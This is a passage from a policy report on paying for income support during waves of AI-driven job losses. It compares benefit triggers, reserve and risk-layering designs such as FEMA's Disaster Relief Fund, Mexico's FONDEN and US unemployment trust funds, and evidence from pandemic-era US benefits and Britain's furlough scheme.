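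Anthropic (2026), which has a commercial interest in how governments respond to AI, sorts its proposals into three tiers by unemployment rate. Tier 1, at about 5 percent, covers preparations Anthropic recommends making now, including wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts for the public. Tier 2, at about 10 percent, adds longer unemployment benefits and monthly payments to people who have exhausted those benefits or can't find a first job. At that point Anthropic would also support rules that slow displacement, provided they apply to every firm. Tier 3 begins when unemployment exceeds historical peaks, and may require new taxes and a lasting replacement for income from work.

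Tiers make it easier to agree on a plan before anyone knows how bad the disruption will be, but Anthropic's are too far apart to work as triggers. American unemployment has reached 10 percent in only three periods since the Second World War, and it never does in the two-wave example. If governments waited for that level before slowing layoffs, many would already have happened. "Historical peaks" could mean the 14.8 percent of April 2020 or the roughly 25 percent of 1933. Anthropic does not specify an averaging period or an exit threshold for any tier.

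The framework gives more useful guidance on what to monitor. Anthropic wants governments to track participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income alongside unemployment, and to set up a small unit to flag early signs of trouble. It also wants AI companies, including itself, to report how businesses use their products and what happens to workers. It expects governments to phase out some of the earlier measures if the fall in demand for labour proves lasting. As benefit extensions grow longer, it would move payments towards a common floor instead of tying them to former pay indefinitely. That would limit the cost of a long wave, but the largest cuts would fall on people whose mortgages and other commitments reflect a higher salary.

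Dynan and colleagues suggest two triggers without giving numbers. If unemployment stayed above a set level, a new version of Trade Adjustment Assistance would begin. If capital's share of national income rose above a set level, the government would start buying shares in companies on the public's behalf. Capital's share is a slow statistic, but using it here is sensible because a fund that buys shares over decades loses little by starting a year late. The fund does risk buying after share prices have already risen in expectation of AI profits.

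| Proposal | What starts support | What people get | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese | State unemployment of 6.5, 8, 9 and 10 percent | Up to 73 weeks of benefits in total, with higher weekly payments | Unemployment falls below the threshold |
| The 2025 bill behind Wyden's | Half-point national rise, or 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5 percent | 13 to 52 extra weeks | Claimants finish their remaining weeks |
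| Anthropic | About 10 percent, then above historical peaks | Longer benefits, basic payments, later a lasting income | No set rule |
| Dynan and colleagues | Lasting high unemployment, or a high capital share | Help for displaced workers, or public share ownership | No set rule |

Of these proposals, the 2025 schedule is the closest to a usable law. It would be stronger with a condition based on the employment rate, which none of them sets out.

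### When legislators can override the rule

The evidence for replacing votes with triggers is weaker than one might expect. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared 18 possible sets of triggers with what Congress did between 2001 and 2015. For the same total cost, every set would have paid extended benefits at times when jobs were, on average, less scarce than when Congress paid them. Adding Sahm's rule made the targeting worse in every version, because it can fire when unemployment is still low.

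Judging emergency benefits by how well they were targeted on average leaves out the harm from uncertainty. The benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012 while Congress argued, and people who had planned on the money suddenly lost it. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues also caution that Congress may not act as well in future. AI adds another reason for doubt, since legislators have plenty of experience with recessions but none with repeated waves of displacement.

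With a trigger, support continues unless legislators vote to stop it, so it doesn't lapse when they can't agree to renew it. The Economic Policy Institute warns that a separate unemployment programme for AI would be vulnerable each time Congress had to renew it. Permanent triggers inside the ordinary benefit system would avoid that risk.

Budget rules discourage legislators from passing triggers in quiet years. When the Congressional Budget Office assesses a bill, it counts the expected cost of future extensions. Its baseline leaves out the emergency extensions that Congress nearly always passes, so the trigger's cost appears as new spending. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that triggers would cost almost no more than the emergency extensions Congress has passed in the past.

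A legislature can't permanently bind the next one, and it shouldn't try to. In December 2010, Congress temporarily let states compare current unemployment with the previous three years instead of two, because the original rule was about to cut off benefits while jobs were still scarce. A law could allow changes like this by a simple vote and keep support running until the vote. It should also protect the statisticians who produce the figures. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report, and the pressure on statisticians will be greater if a change of a tenth of a point can release billions of dollars.

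Legislators are most likely to suspend a trigger when they can't pay for it. A rule that provides 39 extra weeks of support adds to government spending when tax revenue may be falling and lenders may be nervous, so the government needs to arrange the money before the trigger takes effect.

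## Building, drawing down and refilling a reserve

A government can pay for triggered support from its annual budget, savings or new borrowing. It has to decide which to use first, and which to use when that runs out.

### Repaying debt or holding a fund

An indebted government with money to spare could repay some of its debt, then borrow again when a wave of AI job losses comes. Its debt minus its savings would be the same as if it had put the money in a separate fund of short-term bonds. Suppose the spare money is 1.5 percent of GDP. Repaying debt that costs 4 percent saves 0.06 percent of GDP a year in interest, while bonds paying 3 percent would earn 0.045 percent. The fund therefore costs 0.015 percent of GDP a year, or nearly $5 billion in an economy the size of the United States.

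Repaying debt is usually better than saving cash for a government that can borrow quickly in its own currency. The US Treasury sells bonds every week, so a cash reserve would add little. The delays come from Congress, which has to authorise the spending. The most useful reserve for the federal government would therefore be a standing law that lets it borrow and spend up to a set amount once a trigger is met.

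A highly indebted euro area country has more reason to hold cash, because lenders could pull back just as layoffs begin. Even if it pays 6 percent on its debt and earns 3 percent on its savings, a fund of 1.5 percent of GDP costs only 0.045 percent of GDP a year, a low price for getting through a few months without access to credit. But the headline debt ratio stays 1.5 points higher than if the country had repaid debt with the money, and a cabinet that watches that ratio may cut support sooner.

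American states need savings because paying off the loan for a bridge doesn't let them borrow to support unemployed residents. A developing country with dollar debts also needs some cash, because it borrows slowly and at high rates. But the money it saves can't go to schools or clinics that need it now.

Supporters of separate funds also say that money in a fund is harder to divert than borrowing room gained by repaying debt, which the next finance minister can use for a tax cut. *Rainy Day Funds and State Government Savings* (Knight and Levinson, 1999) found that each dollar American states put into such funds raised their total savings by a dollar, so states did not save less elsewhere. However, the study couldn't rule out that states already planning to save were the ones that set up funds. A legislature can also divert money from a fund or abolish it, and both have happened to disaster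 funds.

### Paying for small and large shocks differently

Risk layering means arranging different sources of money in advance to pay for small, medium and very large shocks. The Financial Protection Forum's *Risk Layering Explained* (2025) explains that no single source is both suitable and affordable for every kind of risk. Ghesquiere and Mahul (2010) worked out the approach for developing countries at the World Bank in *Financial Protection of the State against Natural Disasters*. They compare sources by speed, size and price, which they express as a multiple of the average loss the source covers.

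| Source of money | Price | Time to arrive | Amount available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves and money moved from other programmes | 1 to 2 | Up to a month | Small |
| Credit agreed in advance | 1 to 2 | Up to a month | Medium |
| New bonds sold at home | 1 to 2 | Three to nine months | Medium |
| Emergency loans and bonds from abroad | 1 to 2 | Three to six months | Large |
| Insurance and catastrophe bonds | 2 or more | One to six months | Large |

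A catastrophe bond is a loan that the government doesn't have to repay in full if a specified disaster occurs. Investors accept that risk in return for a higher interest rate.

Ghesquiere and Mahul advise governments to first secure money for the losses that happen every few years, using the budget and a reserve, then arrange credit for larger losses, and buy insurance only for rare and very severe ones. They doubt that reserves can grow very large, because other demands and political pressure make it nearly impossible to save beyond a certain level. Credit is limited too, since a country with high debt may not be able to borrow more even with a credit agreement in place.

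A reserve is most useful in the first few months of a crisis, before a government has had time to sell bonds. After an earthquake, a government must pay for food and shelter at once, but most of the rebuilding costs come later. Similarly, after a wave of job losses, benefits are due within weeks, while the costs of retraining and public jobs come over the following year or two. A government that can still sell bonds in a crisis could therefore manage with a reserve that covers only about six months of benefits.

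The World Bank offers pre-arranged disaster credit, which could serve as a model. In 2010 a country could arrange to borrow up to $500 million or 0.25 percent of its GDP, whichever was less, for an upfront fee of 0.5 percent. To qualify, it needed sound economic policies and a programme for reducing disaster risk. Costa Rica arranged $65 million in September 2008 and drew about $15 million after an earthquake the following January. A lender offering similar credit for job losses could require, for example, a working benefit system and up-to-date earnings records.

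Money can also be held up inside the government. Ghesquiere and Mahul point out that if Indonesia's disaster agency had bought insurance, the payout would have gone to the treasury first, delaying its use. They recommend rehearsing a disaster with everyone who would handle the money, including the budget office. A finance ministry could rehearse a wave of layoffs the same way to see how long the first payment takes to reach someone.

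### A reserve over two waves

Suppose a government budgets 0.5% of GDP a year for displaced workers. If a wave of job losses costs more, a reserve covers the next 1.5% of GDP, and borrowing that parliament has already approved covers the rest. A wave costing 0.4% of GDP needs only the budgeted money. A wave costing 3% uses all of the budgeted money and the reserve, plus borrowing equal to 1% of GDP.

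The budget line is available again the following year, but the reserve takes longer to refill. If it regains 0.25 points a year, it holds 0.5 points after two years. If a second wave then costs as much as the first, the government takes 0.5 points from the budget and 0.5 from the reserve, and borrows 2, twice as much as it borrowed for the first wave.

| Years after the first wave | Reserve | Borrowing if the next wave costs 3 | Borrowing if it costs 4.5 |
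|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

If parliament approved only the 1 point needed in the first wave, the government would need a new vote in the middle of the second. Covering both waves requires approval to borrow 3 points in total, and a third equal wave two years later would raise that to 5. Parliament should also specify how repayments affect the limit, since otherwise an old loan could use up room meant for the next wave.

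After the first wave, the government could use its 0.25 points a year to repay the loan instead of refilling the reserve. Ignoring interest, its final debt would be 3 points either way. If it repaid the loan, it would owe 0.5 points when the second wave arrived and then borrow 2.5. Repaying saves a little interest, but refilling lets the government borrow less during the second wave, so a government that worries about its access to credit should refill first.

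If the government saved faster, at 0.5 points a year, the reserve would hold 1 point after two years and the second wave would require only 1.5 points of borrowing. But the government would have to find that half a point each year through taxes or spending cuts while many people who lost jobs in the first wave were still looking for work.

### The US Disaster Relief Fund

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) manages the Disaster Relief Fund, which pays for most of the US government's immediate response to storms, fires and other disasters. The president usually releases the money by declaring a disaster at a state's request. Congress adds money every year, and unspent amounts carry over.

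The Congressional Research Service's *The Disaster Relief Fund* (2025) explains that FEMA calculates its yearly request by taking the ten-year average cost of disasters below $500 million each and adding what it expects to spend on larger ones that have already happened. For new disasters above $500 million, FEMA asks for only $2 billion to cover the first costs. Four such disasters added more than $4.4 billion of unplanned spending in the 2024 fiscal year.

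FEMA has changed the averaging period without solving this problem. According to Painter (2024), in *The Disaster Relief Fund*, it used a five-year average in the 1990s and moved to a ten-year average in 2013. Both versions left out the worst events, such as the Northridge earthquake, the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. Including them would not help much. If support for displaced workers cost 0.1 percent of GDP in nine years out of ten and 3 percent in the other, the ten-year average would be 0.39 percent, which is nearly four times the cost in a normal year and about an eighth of the cost in a wave year.

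FEMA's Disaster Relief Fund depends on emergency votes in Congress, which have provided most of its money. When the fund runs low before Congress acts, FEMA keeps paying for urgent help and puts long-term rebuilding on hold. It did this in ten of the 22 years from 2003 to 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Disaster Relief Fund State of Play* (2026) reports that the 2024 pause delayed about $9.5 billion of spending, which became due the following year. If an equivalent fund for workers ran low, it would keep paying benefits and postpone retraining, so people would still be waiting for courses when the next wave of job losses began.

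Money also leaves the fund for other purposes. In 2006 Congress took back more than $23.4 billion of the $60 billion it had provided and gave it to other disaster recovery programmes. In 2020 about $42 billion went to extra payments for unemployed people during the pandemic, more than half of what the fund committed for major disasters that year. The payments helped people in need but left less money for hurricanes.

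The White House proposed a better-funded design for the 2002 budget, a $5.6 billion reserve based on average spending on extraordinarily large events. Congress did not adopt the reserve, which would have covered only events that were "sudden, urgent, unforeseen, and not permanent". Those conditions would also keep routine spending out of a reserve for workers, but they would exclude a slow decline in hiring or a lasting fall in employment. An AI reserve would need to cover the first year or two of any wave, since nobody can tell early on whether the losses are permanent.

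### Mexico's FONDEN and its abolition

Mexico's disaster fund, FONDEN, began operating in 1999. According to the World Bank's *FONDEN* (2012), the law required the government to set aside at least 0.4 percent of the federal budget, about $800 million in 2011, for FONDEN and two smaller disaster programmes. If that wasn't enough, the government had to transfer money from other sources, such as surplus oil revenue.

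To release the money, the interior ministry declared a disaster and assessed the damage, and a committee approved payments to the firms doing the repairs. FONDEN paid the full cost of rebuilding federal property and half the cost for local property. It paid a smaller share after the next disaster if the local government hadn't insured the rebuilt property, which gave mayors and governors a reason to prepare.

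FONDEN couldn't borrow, so it bought cover for the largest disasters. In 2006 it combined a $160 million catastrophe bond with $290 million of reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers and large funds. Ghesquiere and Mahul note that a later $290 million bond would have met hardly 10 percent of the need after a disaster big enough to trigger it. The bond and the reserve together would still have been enough for the first three to six months.

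There is good evidence that FONDEN worked. *Rules for Recovery* (del Valle, de Janvry and Sadoulet, 2020) used the program's rainfall threshold to compare municipalities that qualified for money with those that did not. Those that qualified were 6 percent brighter at night for a year after a disaster, a sign of faster economic recovery. The paper also found that the rules protected the money from political abuse. *Saving Lives with Indexed Disaster Funds* (del Valle, 2024) found that faster rebuilding reduced deaths, probably by restoring access to medical care. Both papers support releasing money by a measurable threshold, though neither shows how well a fund would help people who lost their jobs.

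Despite FONDEN's good results, the Mexican Congress voted in October 2020 to dissolve it along with 108 other public trusts, and the abolition took effect in July 2021. According to the Wilson Center's *Adiós, FONDEN*, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador argued that officials used the trusts as "petty cash" and stole from FONDEN in every emergency. The Mexico Daily Post's *Flooding in Veracruz, Puebla and Hidalgo revives the debate* (2025) reports that audits did find irregularities, but mainly in how states used the money rather than in how the trust managed it. It also reports that the fund held about 35 billion pesos at the time.

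Mexico's disaster spending has depended on annual budget votes since the country abolished its disaster fund, FONDEN. Two years after the abolition, Hurricane Otis did at least $10 billion of damage in and around Acapulco, according to The Independent. Even FONDEN's savings would not have covered a disaster that large, so it's hard to say how much difference the fund would have made.

Mexico kept its catastrophe bond, which provided $485 million of cover. A government that abolishes a trust gets the cash immediately, but it gains little by cancelling cover it has already bought. For AI job losses, a credit agreement with an international lender might therefore survive a change of government when a domestic fund would not. Publishing every payment from a domestic fund would also make accusations of theft easier to check.

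### American unemployment trust funds

Unemployment trust funds are the closest existing design to a reserve for displaced workers. Employers pay a payroll tax into their state's account at the US Treasury. The account builds up in good years and pays benefits to everyone who qualifies, without a new legislative vote. If it runs out, the state can keep paying by borrowing from the federal government, which makes this a form of layering that uses savings first and credit second.

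The U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026* (2026) judges each fund by its average high cost multiple:

$$\text{multiple} = \frac{B/W}{\bar{c}}.$$

Here $B$ is the fund's balance, $W$ is a year's total wages in the state, and $\bar{c}$ is the average of the three highest yearly ratios of benefits to wages in the last twenty years. A multiple of 1 means the fund could pay benefits for a year at the average rate of its three worst years, and the department treats this as the minimum to hold before a recession. Colorado's fund holds 0.55 percent of wages and its $\bar{c}$ is 1.36 percent, so its multiple is 0.40, enough for about five months of benefits at that rate. Alaska's multiple is 2.45.

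At the start of 2020, 31 states met the standard. Federal loans to states still reached $54.7 billion in April 2021. By January 2026 only 18 states met the standard, so the system would enter an AI wave weaker than it entered the pandemic.

California, which last met the standard in 1990, is the clearest failure. The Bond Buyer's *California faces heavy burden from unemployment insurance debt* reports that the state's fund held $3.3 billion at the start of 2020, ran out that summer and was $18 billion in debt by December. Five years later California still owed $21.4 billion, and its interest bill for the 2025 fiscal year was $628 million. AEI's *Bill Would Require States to Use Future Federal Funds* (2026) puts the loan at $18.3 billion in May 2026. It was probably lower then because employers pay much of the year's tax in spring. CalTax (2026), a taxpayers' association, cites a state forecast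 that the debt will reach $22 billion by the end of the year.

If a state doesn't repay its loan, the federal government collects from the state's employers. Their federal unemployment tax rises by 0.3 percentage points for each further year the loan is outstanding. In 2025 Californian employers paid 1.8 percent instead of the usual 0.6 percent. The tax applies to the first $7,000 of each worker's pay, so the increase came to $84 per worker. Making people slightly more expensive to employ is an odd way to pay for job losses caused by AI, although $84 is too little to change many hiring decisions.

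If AI reduces total wages, a payroll tax will bring in less money as claims grow. The solvency measure doesn't account for this, and it compares savings only with the cost of past recessions. If a wave cost twice as much as the recessions in the formula, a fund with a multiple of 1 would last six months.

A federal rule worth copying lets states borrow without interest for part of the year if they reached a multiple of 1 within the last five years and haven't cut their tax rates too far since. In 2026, 18 states qualify. The rule gives cheap emergency credit to governments that saved, which partly answers an objection in the Tax Policy Center's *Beyond Bailouts* that states save too little because they expect the federal government to rescue them.

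### Rules for withdrawing and refilling

Most American states also keep rainy-day funds to cover shortfalls in their general budgets. News From The States' *State savings weaken, budget pressures increase, analysis warns* reports that these funds held $174 billion in fiscal year 2025. The median state could run on its fund alone for 47.8 days, down from a record 54.5 days a year earlier. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Reserves & Balances* (2026), this was the first decline since the 2007–09 recession.

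For the state with $20 billion of revenue in the earlier example, 47.8 days of spending is about $2.6 billion, enough to cover its $1 billion yearly shortfall for around two and a half years. But Wyoming could run for 320 days on its savings and New Jersey for less than a day, and New Jersey can't draw on Wyoming's savings. Even if states could pool their rainy-day funds and the $75 billion in their unemployment trust funds, the total would be about 0.8 percent of GDP, roughly half the reserve in the two-wave example.

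Some governments save and then don't use the money. In *When to Use State Rainy Day Funds* (2017), Pew Charitable Trusts describes how Delaware faced a $750 million shortfall after the 2008 crisis. Its reserve held $186 million, the legal maximum, but policymakers left it untouched. Officials may hold back because things could get worse, or because they would soon have to put the money back. ITEP, a tax research group, warns that strict refilling rules can deter withdrawals.

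Clear rules seem to help governments build reserves. The dissertation *Essays on the political economy of state government saving* finds that funds with explicit rules for deposits and withdrawals help states save. A reserve for displaced workers could open automatically when the benefit trigger is met, so nobody would have to decide whether the situation is bad enough. Spending more of the reserve on the first wave would leave less for later ones, so the law could set a limit that only a vote can lift.

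A government could start refilling the reserve once unemployment has been below the exit threshold for a year and the employment rate has recovered. A fixed start date would be simpler, but it could force the government to raise taxes while layoffs were still high. If employment never recovers, refilling won't start, and the government will need permanent revenue instead.

### Why AI job losses differ from storms

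Past losses are a poor guide to how large an AI reserve should be, because a ten-year average calculated in 2026 would cover a period when AI displaced few people. A government has to base the size of its reserve on scenarios and on what it can afford, and revise the figure as evidence arrives.

Waves of AI job losses may also be linked. If a new model lets insurers replace their claims staff, a better model may let banks replace some of their own workers, whereas one hurricane makes little difference to the chance of another the next year. If the chance of a wave is normally 10 percent a year, the chance of at least one in the next two years is 19 percent. If a first wave raises the yearly chance to 30 percent, the chance of another within two years is 51 percent. The reserve in the example would be no more than a third full during those two years, when the government was most likely to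 need it.

Later waves could also be larger, as AI becomes able to do more kinds of work. Governments will have to rely mostly on their capacity to borrow for protection against linked and growing waves, because no realistic reserve refills fast enough.

Insurance is the weakest part of the disaster model when applied to AI. Insurers can predict their total losses if they cover many separate risks that rarely strike together. In the Caribbean, sixteen countries share a disaster insurance facility with about $200 million to cover claims, which works because a single storm seldom hits all of them. If the countries' losses have correlation $\rho$ and are equally variable, sharing reduces the standard deviation of each country's loss to a fraction

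$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{16}}$$

of what it would face alone. With unrelated losses, the fraction is 25 percent. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 90 percent, so sharing achieves almost nothing. AI companies can release the same model in most countries on the same day, which makes a high correlation plausible. Differences in regulation and adoption would spread the losses out somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much.

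Insurance is expensive even for ordinary disasters. According to Ghesquiere and Mahul, cover for a once-in-a-century loss often costs more than four times the average yearly loss, and cover for a one-in-seven-year loss costs nearly twice the average yearly loss. At the one-in-seven-year rate, insuring against a 3-point wave would cost about 0.86 percent of GDP a year, over three times what the government in the example saves. Insurers would probably charge more to cover AI disruption, since they would have to pay most of their customers at once.

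### Paying into the reserve from AI profits

A government could fill the reserve from AI profits, which may grow as wages shrink. Taxes are the simplest way to do this, but existing taxes collect little of that income. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the US Treasury receives 15 percent of new capital income. At that rate, AI would have to add profits worth about 1.7 percent of GDP to provide the 0.25 percent of GDP a year in the example.

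The government could instead own part of the companies. Dynan and colleagues describe a proposal for companies that develop generative AI to make a one-time tax payment in shares. If the companies were worth 30 percent of GDP and handed over 5 percent of their shares, the public would receive shares worth 1.5 percent of GDP, enough to fill the reserve without borrowing. It would be difficult to decide what counts as an AI company, because nearly every large firm builds or uses AI.

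Shares have some advantages over taxes. A narrow majority can cut a tax rate, but selling off a public shareholding would meet more political and legal resistance. Companies also work hard to reduce their taxable profits so they can pay their owners more. As an owner, the public would receive part of what they save in tax.

A government that borrows to buy shares is betting that they will return more than the interest on the debt. If it borrows 3 percent of GDP and the shares lose half their value, it still owes 3 percent of GDP but owns shares worth only 1.5 percent. Dynan and colleagues add that a budget forecast can look healthier than it is if it counts the expected return on shares without allowing for risk. A parliament might then plan spending around gains that never arrive.

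A public fund that buys only listed shares could miss much of the wealth from AI, which may go to early investors before ordinary funds can buy in. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent recently. The fund could invest in private companies too, but it would need more skilled managers and would sometimes lose money very publicly.

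### When AI shares would offset job losses

AI shares would protect the budget if they gained value in the same years that AI displaced workers. This could happen if AI suddenly became much better at office work, companies replaced staff faster than investors had expected, and AI developers earned most of the gains. If investors had expected these changes, share prices would already reflect the profits, and a government that bought at those prices would get no extra return when the layoffs came.

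Even after a surprise, if AI developers compete hard and keep cutting prices, the profits could go to the insurers and banks that use AI while the developers' shares stagnate. A fund that owned shares across the whole economy would capture more of those gains, so it is a safer choice for a government that can't predict which companies will profit.

In a market crash, AI shares and tax revenue would fall together. Georgieva describes a severe case in which disappointing earnings set off losses that "could spread around the world", partly because AI companies invest in and buy from one another. Large technology companies' share of new investment-grade corporate bonds has grown from under 1 percent to 10 percent in two years, so a reserve that held corporate bonds would not be safe either. If the crash also caused a wave of layoffs, the government would have to respond with less tax revenue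 and a smaller reserve.

In the two-wave example, suppose the reserve starts at 1.5 points, the first wave costs 3 points, and AI shares either double or halve just before it.

| What the reserve holds | Borrowing if shares double | Borrowing if shares halve |
|---|---|---|
| Only cash | 1 | 1 |
| Half cash, half AI shares | 0.25 | 1.38 |
| Only AI shares | None, with 0.5 left over | 1.75 |

A reserve that has to pay benefits within weeks should hold cash and short-term government bonds. Shares look attractive on average if a crash and a boom are equally likely, but they would make the government borrow more in a crash, when revenue is falling and lenders are nervous. The savings would come in a boom, when the government could have borrowed easily.

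Government-owned shares make more sense in a separate fund meant for a lasting fall in employment. That fund could hold its shares until prices recovered from a crash, and its income would grow if profits took a larger share of the economy. Countries that import AI have the most to gain from owning foreign AI shares, because they can tax little of the profit. The US government already receives part of that profit through taxes on companies and shareholders.

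Such a fund would take a long time to grow large enough to help much. Dynan and colleagues' worst scenario has 10 million Americans out of work. To give each of them $20,000 a year while paying out 4 percent of its value annually, the fund would have to be worth about 16 percent of GDP. It would need about 36 years to reach that size if it received 0.25 percent of GDP each year and grew 3 percentage points faster than the economy.

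## Running support through repeated waves: evidence from the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic is the best-documented case of governments supporting workers through several waves without knowing how many there would be. Countries with good credit could borrow for each wave, but they had more trouble paying people on time and agreeing on when to end support.

### Five changes in seventeen months

The CARES Act, which the US Congress passed in March 2020, added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit until the end of July and gave extra weeks to people who had used up their regular benefits. It also created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), which covered self-employed and gig workers who couldn't normally claim. Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2022) report in *Lessons Learned from Expanded Unemployment Insurance during COVID-19* that claims rose from 2 million in February to 30 million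 in May and June, when benefits cost close to $120 billion a month.

Congress chose a flat $600 because many states' computer systems couldn't calculate payments as a share of each person's former wage. The typical claimant therefore received 145 percent of their former wage, and the lowest-paid received more than 200 percent. Supermarket staff on similar wages often took home less than people who had lost their jobs, while running a greater risk of infection.

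In late July, Democrats wanted to keep the $600 supplement and some Republicans offered $400. They didn't agree, so the supplement dropped to zero. President Trump then ordered a temporary $300 payment from disaster funds, but most of that money arrived after the weeks it was meant to cover. Congress restored a $300 supplement at the end of December, and the American Rescue Plan continued it in March 2021. That law let states opt out, according to The Conference Board, a business research group.

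| Date | Decision | Size of the whole law | Weekly supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | CARES Act | About $2.2 trillion | $600 |
| August 2020 | Congress lets the supplement lapse | None | Zero, then $300 for up to six weeks |
| December 2020 | New relief law | About $900 billion | $300 |
| March 2021 | American Rescue Plan | $1.9 trillion | $300 |
| June and July 2021 | About half the states withdraw | None | Zero in those states |
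| September 2021 | Federal programmes end | None | Zero |

Whittaker and Isaacs (2022), in *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Benefits*, count 26 states that announced an early end to some or all of the federal benefits. Courts in Indiana and Maryland ordered those states to keep paying. In the other 24 states, the supplement changed five times in seventeen months for someone who lost a job in April 2020 and stayed out of work until September 2021, and none of those changes depended on how hard it was to find a job.

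### What the extra money did

The supplements raised spending a lot and slowed people's return to work a little. In *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2022) used bank records covering about 1.5 million spells of unemployment. Overwhelmed state offices had paid some people in April 2020 but others who lost their jobs at the same time only in June. Comparing the two groups, the researchers found that people spent 42 cents of each extra dollar within a month. Comparisons around later changes in the supplement gave lower figures, down to 27 cents.

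Household spending fell as soon as the $600 weekly unemployment supplement ended, even though the end date was public. Households had saved part of the money but did not cut back in advance, and the researchers could match the data only by assuming that people behaved as if the change surprised them. A government can't count on families to prepare for the end of support just because it announces the date.

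The researchers measured the effect on work by looking at what happened when supplements started and stopped, and by comparing people whose benefits changed a lot with people whose benefits changed less. The supplements lowered the share of claimants who started a new job each week by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. That was large relative to a rate of only about 2 percent at the time, but it involved few jobs because so few people were being hired. The $600 supplement reduced total employment by less than 0.8 percent. Over the whole period, supplements accounted for about 5 percent of the shortfall in employment and more than 20 percent of the recovery in spending.

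Ganong and colleagues estimate that about half of the gap between their result and earlier, larger estimates comes from paying a temporary supplement while hiring is already weak. That half should carry over to other crises. The rest comes from conditions specific to the pandemic, such as employers calling their old staff back.

The US government also sent payments to most households, whether or not anyone in them had lost a job. These payments cost $844 billion over 2020 and 2021, compared with $912 billion for unemployment benefits. In the researchers' model, a government that wanted only to raise consumer spending should give each unemployed household up to $2,000 before making any universal payments. Universal payments are therefore the first thing to leave out if a treasury may face another wave.

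### The states that stopped early

The early withdrawals in 2021 are an unusually good test of what happens when support ends. In *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance*, Coombs, Dube and colleagues (2021) followed 18,648 people, mostly on low incomes, who were drawing benefits in late April. The researchers compared people in 19 states that withdrew in June with people in 23 that continued, and adjusted for how long they had been out of work.

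By early August, the early withdrawal of pandemic unemployment benefits had cut the share of people receiving benefits by 35 percentage points and raised the share with a job by 4.4 points. Average benefits fell by $278 a week, earnings rose by $14, and spending fell by $145. The published version, *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (Coombs, Dube and colleagues, 2022), covered the period to early September and found a larger employment gain of 6.8 points. By then, people had lost an average of $2,529 in benefits and gained $292 in earnings, or about 12 cents for each dollar lost.

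Ending benefits altogether seems to have raised employment much more than removing only the $300 supplement. Among people who had been out of work since February or earlier, many of whom lost all their benefits, withdrawal raised employment by 23 percent. Among those who lost their jobs in May, who generally lost only the supplement, employment rose by 2 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

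Holzer, Hubbard and Strain (2021) found a stronger effect in *Did Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Reduce Employment?* Using a national survey, they found that ending the benefits early raised unemployed people's monthly chance of moving into work by 14 percentage points, from a base of 21 percent. They estimate that if every state had ended the benefits in June, national unemployment would have been about 0.3 percentage points lower that July and August. They also found that ending the benefits early reduced the share of households with no difficulty paying their expenses by about a twentieth, and they call the overall effect on welfare ambiguous.

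Arbogast and Dupor (2022), in *The Jobs Effect of Ending Pandemic Unemployment Benefits*, estimate that for every 100 people who stopped receiving benefits, about 27 more people had jobs two months later. Figures from Coombs and colleagues (2022) imply about 19. The estimates differ partly because Coombs and colleagues studied low-income users of a single financial app, while Arbogast and Dupor's result depends mostly on states that waited until September to end benefits. But even the higher estimate leaves 73 of every 100 without a matching job, at a time when American employers were advertising a record number of vacancies. Ending benefits when vacancies are scarce would presumably move fewer people into work.

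### Britain's furlough scheme

Britain paid employers to keep their staff. The government announced the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme, usually called furlough, three days before the first national lockdown in March 2020. It covered up to 80 percent of the wages of employees who had no work to do. *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation*, by HMRC, the tax authority that ran the scheme, puts the cost at £70 billion for 11.7 million jobs.

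Ministers first planned for furlough to last about three months. They extended it twice, to 31 October 2020, and made employers pay a growing share of the cost from August. Its planned replacement, the Job Support Scheme, would have subsidised only people who worked at least a third of their usual hours. Employers would have paid for the hours worked and a third of the hours not worked, and the government would have paid for another third of the hours not worked.

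This made it expensive to share out work, since two people on half their hours would have cost an employer a third more than one person working full time. As infections rose, the government made the replacement for furlough more generous. It then shelved the replacement on the day furlough was due to end, when the prime minister announced a second lockdown for England. The government extended furlough for a month, then to March, then April, and finally to the end of September 2021.

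For many workers the October reversal probably came too late. An employer planning 100 or more redundancies must start consulting staff at least 45 days before the first dismissal, so firms planning layoffs on that scale for the end of October had to start consulting in September. Between September and November 2020 British employers made nearly 400,000 people redundant, a record at the time, though weak demand would have caused some of those layoffs anyway.

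The final withdrawal went much better. The government paid 80 percent of wages until June 2021, then 70 percent in July and 60 percent in August and September, with employers making up the difference. More than a million jobs were still on furlough when the scheme closed. Yet official forecasters found that the closure caused only 2.6 percent of later job moves, according to the National Audit Office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic*. Employers had a record number of vacancies that autumn, so this evidence supports withdrawing help slowly when the labour market is strong, but it would be risky to expect the same result in a weak one.

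The forecasts were also far too high. Unemployment peaked at just over 5 percent, about half the peak forecast in July 2020, which assumed that support would end that October. The extensions are an obvious reason for the difference, but the schemes also cost much less than the departments had estimated.

*The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme (CJRS) final evaluation July 2023* (HMRC, 2023) estimates that furlough directly protected around 4 million jobs and that its social benefits were about four times its cost. On those figures, roughly a third of the subsidised jobs needed the subsidy, and each protected job cost about £17,500. The tax authority was evaluating its own scheme, though Joyce (2023) says in *Government publishes new evidence on impacts of income and job protection schemes* that he reviewed drafts as an outside economist.

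### Germany and the EU's shared loans

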